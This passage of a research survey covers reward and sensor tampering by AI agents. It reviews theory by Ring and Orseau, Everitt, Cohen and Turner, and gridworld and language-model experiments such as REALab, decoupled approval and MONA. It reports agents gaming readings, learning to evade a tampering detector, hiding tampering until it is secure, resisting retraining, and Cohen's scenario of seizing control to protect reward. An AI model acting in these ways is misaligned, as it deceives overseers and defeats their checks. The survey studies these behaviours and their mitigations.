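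The prediction-seeking agent earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to output something predictable, which hides the real world from it. The knowledge-seeking agent instead wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and the output of a program it wrote itself rules out very few. Ring and Orseau argue that the fully informed version of this agent would not use the box consistently, and they expect a version that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly. It has no interest in making paperclips either, so it is a poor model for a factory, but it shows that wanting information and wanting a passing reading can lead to opposite behaviour.

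Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the box already supplies the maximum reward and only a change to the agent could stop that reward. The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict. It might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The paper offers arguments for most of these results rather than full proofs.

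### Paying for histories or beliefs

The reinforcement-learning agent fakes its reward because the reward depends only on what comes out of the box. One remedy is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that some reward function of this kind avoids input tampering if a deterministic policy can reliably perform the task. The history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can give reward only while it has. In the grid with the fake diamonds, the function rewards an agent that steps up, steps right and stops, and gives no reward to one that visits the tile with the fakes.

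They admit that this is impractical. A designer who could write down the right policy could simply program the agent to follow it. Designers need a reward function that can detect a finished task without advance information about how the agent will do it, and the proof doesn't show how to find one.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a different answer to the delusion box in 2012, and Everitt and colleagues develop his idea. A planning agent predicts what it will observe next from its *belief state*, an internal summary of what it has learned. Hibbard would compute the reward from the belief state instead of from the latest observation. Taping up a photograph then changes neither the agent's belief about the clips nor its reward.

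For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, this can work exactly. Suppose its reward is its credence that the batch is good. If it makes no clips and tapes up the photograph, its credence is zero. If it runs the belt and looks at the honest counter, it sees a pass with probability 0.970 and becomes certain that the batch is good. Otherwise it sees a failure, and its credence falls to 0.33, because about a third of failed readings come from good batches that the camera missed. By the conservation rule, its expected credence is 0.98, the probability that the batch is good. The agent can raise its expected reward only by making better clips, not by looking more, looking less or covering the lens.

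That equality fails if the reward is a threshold on credence. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its final credence is at least 0.95. After it runs the belt, but before it looks at the counter, its credence is already 0.98. If it looks, it has a 3 per cent chance of seeing a failure and dropping below the threshold, so it does better not to look. It might even disable the camera if it couldn't avoid seeing the result. An agent that starts below the threshold will instead look for a lenient test. Rewarding confidence is therefore much safer when the reward rises smoothly with the agent's credence than when it depends on crossing a threshold.

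The agent might also interfere with the process that produces its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning. An agent that takes into account that its model of the world will change may try to preserve its current model, because a later version of itself with a different model might pursue something else. It might therefore resist useful retraining. An agent that plans as if its current model would choose all its future actions has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

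Belief-based reward also has to identify success correctly. One model could represent 90 per cent confidence in success as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function written for the wrong format would reward failure. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task, or the agent has no reason to track that progress in its beliefs.

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argues in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that the remedy is unworkable in general because it requires a known environment, which means designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. Everitt and colleagues ask for less, since they let the agent learn its model and require only that the reward function can interpret it. But their proof takes that interpretation as given, and interpreting a learned model of the whole world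 may be nearly as hard as writing one.

### When the agent wants information

Designers could also have the agent maximise the intended goal itself and treat everything people tell it as evidence about that goal. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning, and illustrate it with another version of the grid. The reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user corrects this if the agent visits, but the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike. A direct learner that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and collects them.

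They prove that a direct learner's only instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward. The proof uses the rule about paths that run through the agent's own actions, and assumes that the data affect the world only through the agent, reveal nothing else about how the world will change, and do not enter the reward directly.

An agent that seeks information can still do harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences. Suppose a polite question would leave the factory agent 99 per cent sure which paperclips the user meant, and an interrogation 99.9 per cent sure. If the agent can make whichever kind it settles on, the interrogation is worth an extra 0.009 of the value of success. If the agent's goal covers only paperclips, the harm to the user doesn't count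 against that gain. The agent would then hurt someone in its search for certainty without tampering, because an interrogation that yields true answers improves the evidence.

Direct learning also depends on the designers telling the agent how the data relate to the intended goal, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn this relationship from experience. One proposal is to assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but that assumption doesn't describe data the agent has corrupted. The agent may also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges to be uninformative.

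De Font Reaulx separates reward from value in a similar way in slides on an "evidentialist" model of learning. A hidden parameter determines what is valuable, and the agent uses reward signals as observations to help estimate it. In the standard model, the agent both learns from the reward and aims for it. If reward is only evidence, the agent learns nothing about what it is trying to achieve by faking it, though it still has to know what the reward is evidence of.

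### A learner that cannot tell the outcome from its signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that no amount of data can refute that conclusion.

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent has to work out where its reward comes from, and it considers two hypotheses. According to the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. According to the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera sees. As long as nothing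 comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them do not change.

The agent could tell the two models apart by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the agent would drop the distal model. The test cannot rule out the other model, because the reward does reach the agent through the camera.

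An interviewer suggested running this experiment during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the message would also need a physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This is a little more complicated than the original proximal model, but it fits the data just as well. He thought that enough such complications might stop an agent from considering proximal models, and said he would like people to investigate this.

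Whether the experiment is worth doing depends on how long the agent expects to benefit. Suppose the factory agent loses the reward from one honest batch, 0.97, by doing the experiment, and that if the proximal model is true, it can gain 0.025 on every later batch by using the photograph instead of running the belt. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of one half, the expected gain exceeds the loss when more than about 78 batches remain. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, more than about 39,000 batches must remain.

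Cohen's agent is unsure what counts as success, whereas Bostrom's knows what it wants and is unsure whether it has succeeded. Cohen's agent can remove its doubt by tampering. In Cohen's case, the search for certainty leads to a false reading, but only because the agent already cares about whatever produces its reward.

After the experiment, the agent wants to be sure that nothing will ever interfere with the camera. Cohen says in the interview that the agent would act to raise its chance of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ if it could. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research, gives the example of defending the sensors against a comet. The agent could always use more energy to make its "fortress" more secure.

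If a breach would make the agent lose the whole million years of reward, that improvement is worth nine ten-millionths of the total, or about eleven months of maximal reward. For an agent that cares only about the next day, it is worth less than a tenth of a second. The reasoning, including the role of cost, is the same as for Bostrom's endless checks, except that this agent is protecting the reading.

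### The six assumptions

Cohen's essay goes through the assumptions behind the argument one by one:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning, and act rationally on that understanding.
3. It will probably not start with a strong bias towards the distal model and against the proximal one.
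4. Experiments that separate the two models will not cost much, according to either model.
5. If we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent experiments and then comes to value the signal. The fifth and sixth extend the argument to an agent that seizes control of the world to protect its reward. Someone could therefore accept that advanced agents would tamper with their measurements and still doubt that they would, or could, take over.

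Cohen agrees that the argument does not apply to some agents. The third assumption fails for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than a model that includes the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records the score. The bias towards the simpler model disappears when an agent's work requires a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway. Even with deliberately optimistic credences, he gives only a 25 per cent chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35 per cent of the extremely advanced agents that people might run without trying to avoid the problem.

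Caring only about the near future undermines the fourth assumption, since an experiment then uses up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. It also makes a fortress pointless. But the agent still has an incentive to use a trick it already knows. In the factory, the photograph raises the chance that the next batch passes. Another weakness, Cohen points out in the interview, is that an agent that cares only about the coming hour may be able to break the clock that tells it when the hour is over.

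His model also predicts that a far-sighted agent would avoid tampering that people could notice and reverse. If it only changed the memory cell that stores its reward, they might shut it down the next day, and it would lose all later reward. It would instead wait until it could tamper securely, so its designers could learn little about what it wants from seeing no tampering.

### Agents that never pursue reward

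All of this assumes that the agent chooses its actions for the reward they will bring. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training by reward does not generally produce such agents. Reward strengthens the computations that led the agent to receive it. Turner's example is an AI that people train by pressing a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the AI's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and put it in the bin. The AI may later learn that the button causes these changes, but it has no reason to press the button itself, because its training strengthened thoughts about rubbish rather than thoughts about reward.

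Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because the same selection favours everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects equally for agents that pursue reward, the object, or anything red. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly want other things. An AI that cares about rubbish would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it might change what it cares about.

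Cohen discusses this objection under his first assumption, but an agent could fully satisfy that assumption and still be the kind Turner describes. It could understand exactly how the camera produces its reward and see that a photograph would fool the camera, yet have no interest in using one. In the formal models, the agent by definition selects actions for their predicted reward, and Turner denies this premise. He accepts that an idealised agent like those Ring and Orseau studied would tamper, but doubts that real training leads towards such an agent.

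Cohen's strongest reply concerns tasks in which the agent has to discover the goal while acting. To do well at a long series of unfamiliar video games, each played fifty times, an agent must spend the first few rounds of each game working out what raises the score and the remaining rounds doing it, which means deliberately pursuing the score. This shows that a capable agent needs to treat some signal as information about success, but not that it values the signal for its own sake. A direct learner would also use the score to work out what to do, and would ignore a score it had faked. The example also doesn't show that an agent that pursues scores in games would do the same in a factory, although Cohen expects a strategy that works so well in new settings to spread to others.

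They also disagree about how much people can tell us about trained agents. Turner suggests that people learn their values partly through reward and mostly don't end up pursuing reward itself. Cohen answers that people have innate drives they did not learn from reward, so they tell us little about an agent trained entirely by reward. He also argues, in the Hear This Idea interview, that evolution is slow and can only learn from real lives. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world, by contrast, could test an agent on imagined cases before they arose.

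The factory figures suggest one reason why training might favour the reading over the goal. Turner's example of the red object assumes that the agent receives reward exactly when it reaches the goal. In the factory, however, about one batch in a hundred is good but fails the reading, so the agent gets no reward for it. Training therefore strengthens whatever helps the agent pass the camera over whatever only makes good clips. The effect could be harmless, such as the agent learning to lay the clips out neatly. The pressure would be greater with a worse instrument, or one that passes bad batches.

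Turner's argument applies mainly to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a world model to plan with. The essay also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may have thoughts about reward that further training could strengthen. Experiments on language models give some evidence about whether this happens.

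### Aiming at a set value

If maximising makes tampering attractive, designers could give the agent a target instead. An *aspiration-based* agent aims to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a set number. A satisficer, by contrast, may still maximise that quantity.

The basic algorithm first computes the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could reach from each state and through each action. At every step, the agent picks one action that would meet or fall short of its target and one that would meet or exceed it. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total match the target. After seeing the result, it adjusts the target for the remaining steps. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target is within the reachable range, the expected total equals the target exactly.

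An agent that aims for an *expected* total of a million paperclips has much less reason to keep checking than Bostrom's agent, which must make *exactly* a million and can always become a little surer that it has. The first agent can stop as soon as its estimate averages a million, however uncertain the estimate is. By the conservation rule, it can't expect another recount to move that average in either direction.

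The target alone doesn't rule out extreme behaviour, though. The agent could reach an expected total of one million clips by making two million half of the time and none the other half. Designers therefore have to add requirements, such as a limit on how much the total can vary, but that limit would give the agent a reason to check again.

If the agent's target is a *reading*, tampering remains an option. Suppose it aims for a pass probability of exactly 0.95. It could run the belt 97.9 per cent of the time or tape up the photograph 95.5 per cent of the time, doing nothing otherwise in either case. Both meet the target exactly, and the algorithm does not favour either. The aspiration removes the agent's reason to prefer the photograph for its higher pass probability (0.995 against 0.970), but does not give it a reason to make clips instead.

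A target above what honest work can achieve again gives the agent a reason to tamper. Suppose the target is 0.99 and the agent can only run the belt, tape up the photograph instead, or do nothing. Honest work falls 0.020 short of the target, and the photograph scores 0.025 higher than honest work, so the agent must use the photograph at least 80 per cent of the time to meet the target. To keep tampering unnecessary, the designers have to set the target no higher than the honest pass rate, which requires them to know how often honest work succeeds and how often the instrument registers that success.

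Defining the target as an outcome would remove the incentive as well as the pressure, because no photograph changes the expected number of clips in the bins. But the designers can give the agent only readings, so they would need a way to make it aim at the clips themselves.

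## Experiments in simulated worlds where agents can reach their sensors

The formal models show when an agent would gain by changing a reading, but not whether a real learning program would discover this. Researchers have used small simulated worlds to test whether one would. A simulator holds the true state of the world, so experimenters can train the agent on a reading it can alter and measure the actual outcome with a separate score that the agent doesn't see.

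### Tomatoes, dirt and apples

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a world in which an agent waters tomato plants by stepping on their tiles. At every step, each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out, and the agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. When the agent stands on one particular cell, a bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, although none has changed. A hidden score counts the plants that really are watered.

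Watering the plants cannot produce as high a reading as the bucket does, because a plant that the agent revisits every 20 steps is wet only about 76 per cent of the time. The bucket keeps the reading perfect for as long as the agent stays in it. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

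Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unfair to expect the agent to avoid the bucket, because nothing in its experience distinguishes the bucket from a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. Cohen's example of the box and the camera raises the same problem. The experiment confirms that these programs maximise the reading they receive, but it can't show that they would choose a false reading over a true one that gave the same reward.

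A more recent cleaning world does include two policies with equal readings. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes an agent that can cover dirt instead of removing it. When trained only on the visible reward, the agent scored 23 while covering dirt twice and removing none. A second agent, trained with an added penalty, never covered dirt and removed some of it, for a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. Its visible reward was also 23, so a designer who saw only that number could not have told the agents apart.

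Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) went further in *REALab* by putting the reward itself within the agent's reach. Their agent walks around a three-dimensional room collecting apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The simulator stores each reward as the distance between two blocks in the room, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later readings. An agent trained on this reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around.

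Kumar and colleagues measure tampering as the gap between the value the simulator writes to the blocks and the value the agent reads from them. They admit they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working. An agent that knocks a block while chasing an apple may produce the same gap as one that moves the block for the reward. They therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

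### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in the apple world. It replaces reward with *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent can then choose the action with the highest approval at each step, without planning ahead. Approval alone does not prevent tampering, because the score still passes through the blocks, and an action that moves the blocks can raise its own score.

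*Decoupled approval* breaks that link by having the agent ask about an action chosen separately from the one it takes. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability. The agent draws one action to take and, independently, one action to ask about.
2. It carries out the first action, which may move the blocks.
3. The supervisor scores the second action, and the score reaches the agent through the blocks.
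4. The learning program uses that score to change the probability of the action the agent asked about, not the one it took.

Suppose that picking an apple deserves a score of 1 and shoving a block deserves 0, but that a shove adds 10 to whatever score comes next. The agent takes each action half of the time. If it asks about the action it takes, shoving appears to be worth 10 and picking an apple 1, so it learns to shove. With decoupling, a question about picking an apple gets an average score of 1 + 5 = 6, because the agent is shoving a block half of the time when it asks. A question about shoving gets an average of 0 + 5 = 5. Shoving raises both averages by the same amount, so picking an apple still scores 1 point higher and the agent learns to do that.

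Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this kind of corruption, the average update to the policy is the same as it would be without tampering. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so a bonus that applies equally to every question doesn't make any action more likely on average.

The proof fails if the bonus depends on the question. If a shove raises only the scores for questions about shoving, the average score for such a question is ten times the probability that the agent is shoving. An agent that shoves less than 10 per cent of the time still learns to prefer apples, but one that shoves more often learns to shove even more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work when such actions are rare, though they have not proved it. Decoupling also cannot help against a change that permanently replaces every score with the same number, as a photograph left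 over the lens would, because the agent then has nothing to learn from.

In the experiment, an episode counted as tampering if the observed score ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The agents used either policy gradients, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, or Q-learning, which estimates each action's value.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
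|---|---|---|
| Reward that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

Training short-sighted agents on approval produced most of the reduction in tampering, even without decoupling. An agent that looks only at the next score has no reason to cross the room to reach a block, and these agents tampered only when their route to an apple took them past one. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, it lowered the rate to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The approval scores came from a network that had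 already learned the task from the true rewards, so the result assumes a very well-informed supervisor.

When training penalises only the tampering that designers can see, an agent can learn to tamper in ways they miss. Tested on a new agent, the detector stopped 98 per cent of episodes. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against the detector, the agent learned to shift the two blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

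### The camera and the two boxes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", relies on short-sightedness without decoupling. The clearest of its three test worlds is a four-by-four grid with a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes that the agent can push. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole.

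The designers want one box in the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 at every step, for at most 50 steps. The episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. However, the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first. Delivering one box always earns less than 1, while delivering both within the 50 steps earns at least 1.50, so the agent earns more by blocking the camera, however long the detour.

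The blocked camera makes finished work look unfinished, the reverse of the factory photograph, which makes unfinished work look finished. Like Bostrom's agent, this one carries on after meeting its goal, but it has no doubt about the first box and continues because the second brings more reward.

### Looking one step ahead

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

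value of an action = reward now + foreseen usefulness

The overseer judges an action's usefulness from the action itself, without seeing what the agent goes on to achieve. The agent can therefore learn useful preparations, but only those whose purpose the overseer understands.

For the camera world, Farquhar and colleagues first computed the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. An action's approval is the value that this policy would still obtain afterwards. Suppose the agent can deliver a box in 8 steps, for a total of 0.92. A step towards blocking the camera would leave it 9 steps from delivering a box with the camera unblocked, for a total of 0.90, while the two-box plan takes 20 steps and yields 1.80. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocks the camera because 1.80 is more than 0.92. With MONA, approval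 covers only one box, so the agent compares 0.90 with 0.92 and goes straight to the hole.

MONA removes the agent's incentive to set up the trick, but the agent would still complete it if only the last step remained. If it started with one box already in the hole and the other beside it, the last push would bring an immediate reward of 1, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would make that push. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of its current action.

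Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon using value iteration, which finds the best action by calculating backwards over a chosen number of steps. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon delivered a single box. As the horizon grew, there were more starting positions from which agents blocked the camera.

They also trained neural networks with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their released data. Ordinary training produced the two-box trick in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent, while MONA produced the trick in none and the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent.

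Farquhar and colleagues tested whether an agent trained with MONA avoids blocking the camera only because it never discovered the trick during training. They started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick in about as many training steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch, so MONA must have changed what was rewarded and not just what the agent tried.

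An agent can safely look further ahead when tampering takes more steps. In another version of the world, with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it began tampering. Designers will rarely know in advance how few steps tampering could take, and in the factory it might take only one. If the counter rewarded the agent in the same step in which it taped up the photograph, a short horizon would not help, and the overseer would have to recognise that the photograph was a bad idea.

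### What the short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons its overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert observers at first took it for a blunder, and an overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the agent collects at least as much reward from any position as the expert would. It can therefore earn more reward than an agent that imitates the expert, but it usually earns less than one trained without restrictions. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems.

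In the camera world, the method appears to sacrifice almost no performance, since the agent did what the designers wanted 99.9 per cent of the time. But the approval came from a complete solution to the task. Designers would rarely have such a solution, and the same is true of Everitt and colleagues' rewards based on the agent's full history. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, agents with a horizon of one step failed more often, and they had to lengthen the horizon to get the box delivered. Some horizons gave good performance without tampering, even with a lot of noise. Choosing such a horizon is easy in a grid where the experimenters can see what every agent does, but it would be much harder elsewhere.

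Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and to the two-box trick, and approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run the agent never performed the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper, so the absence of the trick is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

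Tampering can return if the overseer's approval takes into account how each plan turns out. Farquhar and colleagues found this in a task where a language model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a matching decision and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary training exceeded it by making the summaries more favourable or more critical according to nationality, and the monitor missed this. When the experimenters then based MONA's approval on the decision that a second, unchanging model made after reading the summary, the slanted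 summaries returned. MONA's protection therefore depends on overseers not judging plans by whether they worked, although that is one of the most natural checks to use.

A short horizon can also improve the outcome while lowering the measured reward. In the third task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. On a number-sorting problem, the model trained in the ordinary way wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Under MONA, the model got no credit for writing weak tests that would raise its later score, and it wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the whole task, MONA's programs earned less reward during training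 but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The ordinarily trained model wrote lenient tests because it gained from passing them, much like the factory agent with a threshold to cross.

### A reward with a ceiling

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether tampering can displace a task even when it can earn at most a small, fixed amount of reward. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it earned reward for relieving three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the reward was the fall in the sum of their squares. That sum started at 0.75, so the agent could never collect more than 0.75 in total from its needs.

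Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. The best plan, using the action once or twice and also finishing the task, was worth at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked. With the reset action available, the number of training runs that learned the task fell from 71 out of 80 to 2, and the agents collected about 0.7. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar drop for a different internal reward produced by an automated search, where a free reset action cut the number of successful runs from 20 out of 20 to 4.

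These agents' choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the reset action less often than chance. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, which is a safer description than saying they learned to tamper. A likely explanation is that the reset removed the agents' needs, so they no longer got the relief that would have led them to the key and the door. The reward still favoured finishing, so an analysis of incentives alone would not have revealed this.

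Agents went back to doing the task when the penalty for using the reset was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. In a simplified version of the world, the best plan stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, which is roughly where the agents' behaviour changed.

### The missing experiment

The agents in these worlds change their sensor readings because training rewards them for what follows. The tomato agent puts on the bucket and the box-pushing agent blocks the camera, but neither does so out of uncertainty or after too much checking, because none of these agents has a credence to raise or a check to repeat. The experiments are therefore evidence for the second step of the claim, that an agent that values a reading can come to alter it, but not for the idea that checking leads to tampering.

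Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead an agent looks, and Metoyer varied how much an agent must give up to tamper. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often an agent tampers when the confidence it must reach, or the number of checks it may make, is varied.

Such an experiment could use the factory figures. Experimenters could give an agent a camera that recognises 99 per cent of good batches, a limited number of recounts and a way to cover the lens, and reward it for reaching a required probability of a pass. If agents tamper because honest success is difficult, tampering should become much more common once the required probability exceeds 0.99, whether or not the agents can recount. If checking leads to tampering, agents that can recount should tamper more often than agents with the same requirement and no recounts. A third group, rewarded for good clips whatever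 the camera showed, should leave the lens alone in every condition.

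## Experiments on retrying until a check passes

The agents in the simulated worlds got false readings by interfering with a sensor, but a language model that writes programs can get them just by trying again. It writes a solution and runs the tests. If a test fails, it discards the solution and writes another, until one passes every test or it runs out of tries. This procedure, called *resampling*, doesn't change the tests. The factory equivalent is an agent that scraps every batch the camera rejects and makes a new one.

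### Where accuracy stops rising

Suppose that on each try the model writes a correct solution with probability *p*. The tests pass a correct solution with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. A try therefore produces a correct solution that passes with probability *a* = *pt*, and a solution of either kind that passes with probability *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The model makes another try only if all the earlier ones failed, so its chance of ending up with a correct solution within *N* tries is

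*a* + *a*(1 − *s*) + … + *a*(1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹ = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The last factor is the chance that at least one try passes, and it approaches 1 as the number of tries grows. Accuracy therefore approaches *a*/*s*, the share of passing solutions that are correct.

For example, if a model is right one time in five, and the tests pass every correct solution and one wrong solution in twenty, its chance of success is 20 per cent with one try, 78 per cent with ten and 83.0 per cent with twenty. The limit is 0.2/0.24, so even a million tries give only 83.3 per cent. Tests that passed only one wrong solution in forty would raise the limit to 90.9 per cent.

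Repeated counts of a single batch stop adding information because they all share the camera's fault. Resampling has a limit even when the tests' errors are independent, because each new wrong solution may pass by mistake.

### Hard problems collect the false passes

On any single problem, a solution that passes the tests on the tenth try is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first, but across a mixture of problems, solutions that pass later are less likely to be correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this with two groups of problems. Using figures observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, it counts 58 per cent of problems as easy and the rest as hard. The language model solves an easy problem 87 per cent of the time and a hard one 13 per cent of the time. The tests pass every correct solution and a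 quarter of the wrong ones.

These figures give the following results for a model that stops at its first pass:

| Tries allowed | Correct solution | False pass | Nothing passes | Share of passes on the last try that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 42% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 58% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 62% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | approaches 63% |

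Hard problems make up 83 per cent of those still unsolved after one try and 97 per cent after two. From the third try on, a solution that passes the check is more likely to be wrong than right.

With one try, the pass rate exceeds the true success rate by 11 percentage points. With unlimited tries, every problem ends in a pass, and the gap is 28 points. Retrying alone can therefore make a model confident in wrong solutions, even though it has not touched the tests, does not need to value passing them for its own sake, and has no intent to deceive anyone. So a large gap between measured and true success is weak evidence of tampering. Experimenters who want to measure tampering have to subtract the false passes that honest retrying would produce.

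The number of tries is evidence of whether a solution is correct. In this example, a solution that passes on the first try is correct 84 per cent of the time, and one that passes on the fifth only 38 per cent. An agent that kept count could report the lower figure. A supervisor told only that the tests passed would have no reason to distinguish the two solutions.

How many times the agent should try depends on how much harm a false pass does. Let a correct solution be worth 1, no solution 0, and a false pass −*C*. If *C* is 1, a second try is worthwhile because it adds 8.5 percentage points of correct solutions and 6.1 of false passes. A third try adds 2.8 points of correct solutions and 3.9 of false passes, so the agent should stop after two. If *C* is 2, it should stop after one, and if *C* is above about 5.1, it should not try at all. An agent that scores itself only on whether the check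 passes counts a false pass as a success, so it has no reason to stop early at any value of *C*.

### Tests of the limit on real programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises that each come with a modest set of tests. Other researchers had published extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. Stroebl's team used the ordinary tests as the check and the fuller, hidden tests to judge whether a solution was actually correct. For each model, they collected at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

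In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also cut off the decimal part of each number. It passed the ordinary tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

The less accurate a model was on a single try, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong, and this relationship was nearly linear across several families of models. Even with unlimited tries, some weaker models would have been less accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o was with one. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing solutions were wrong.

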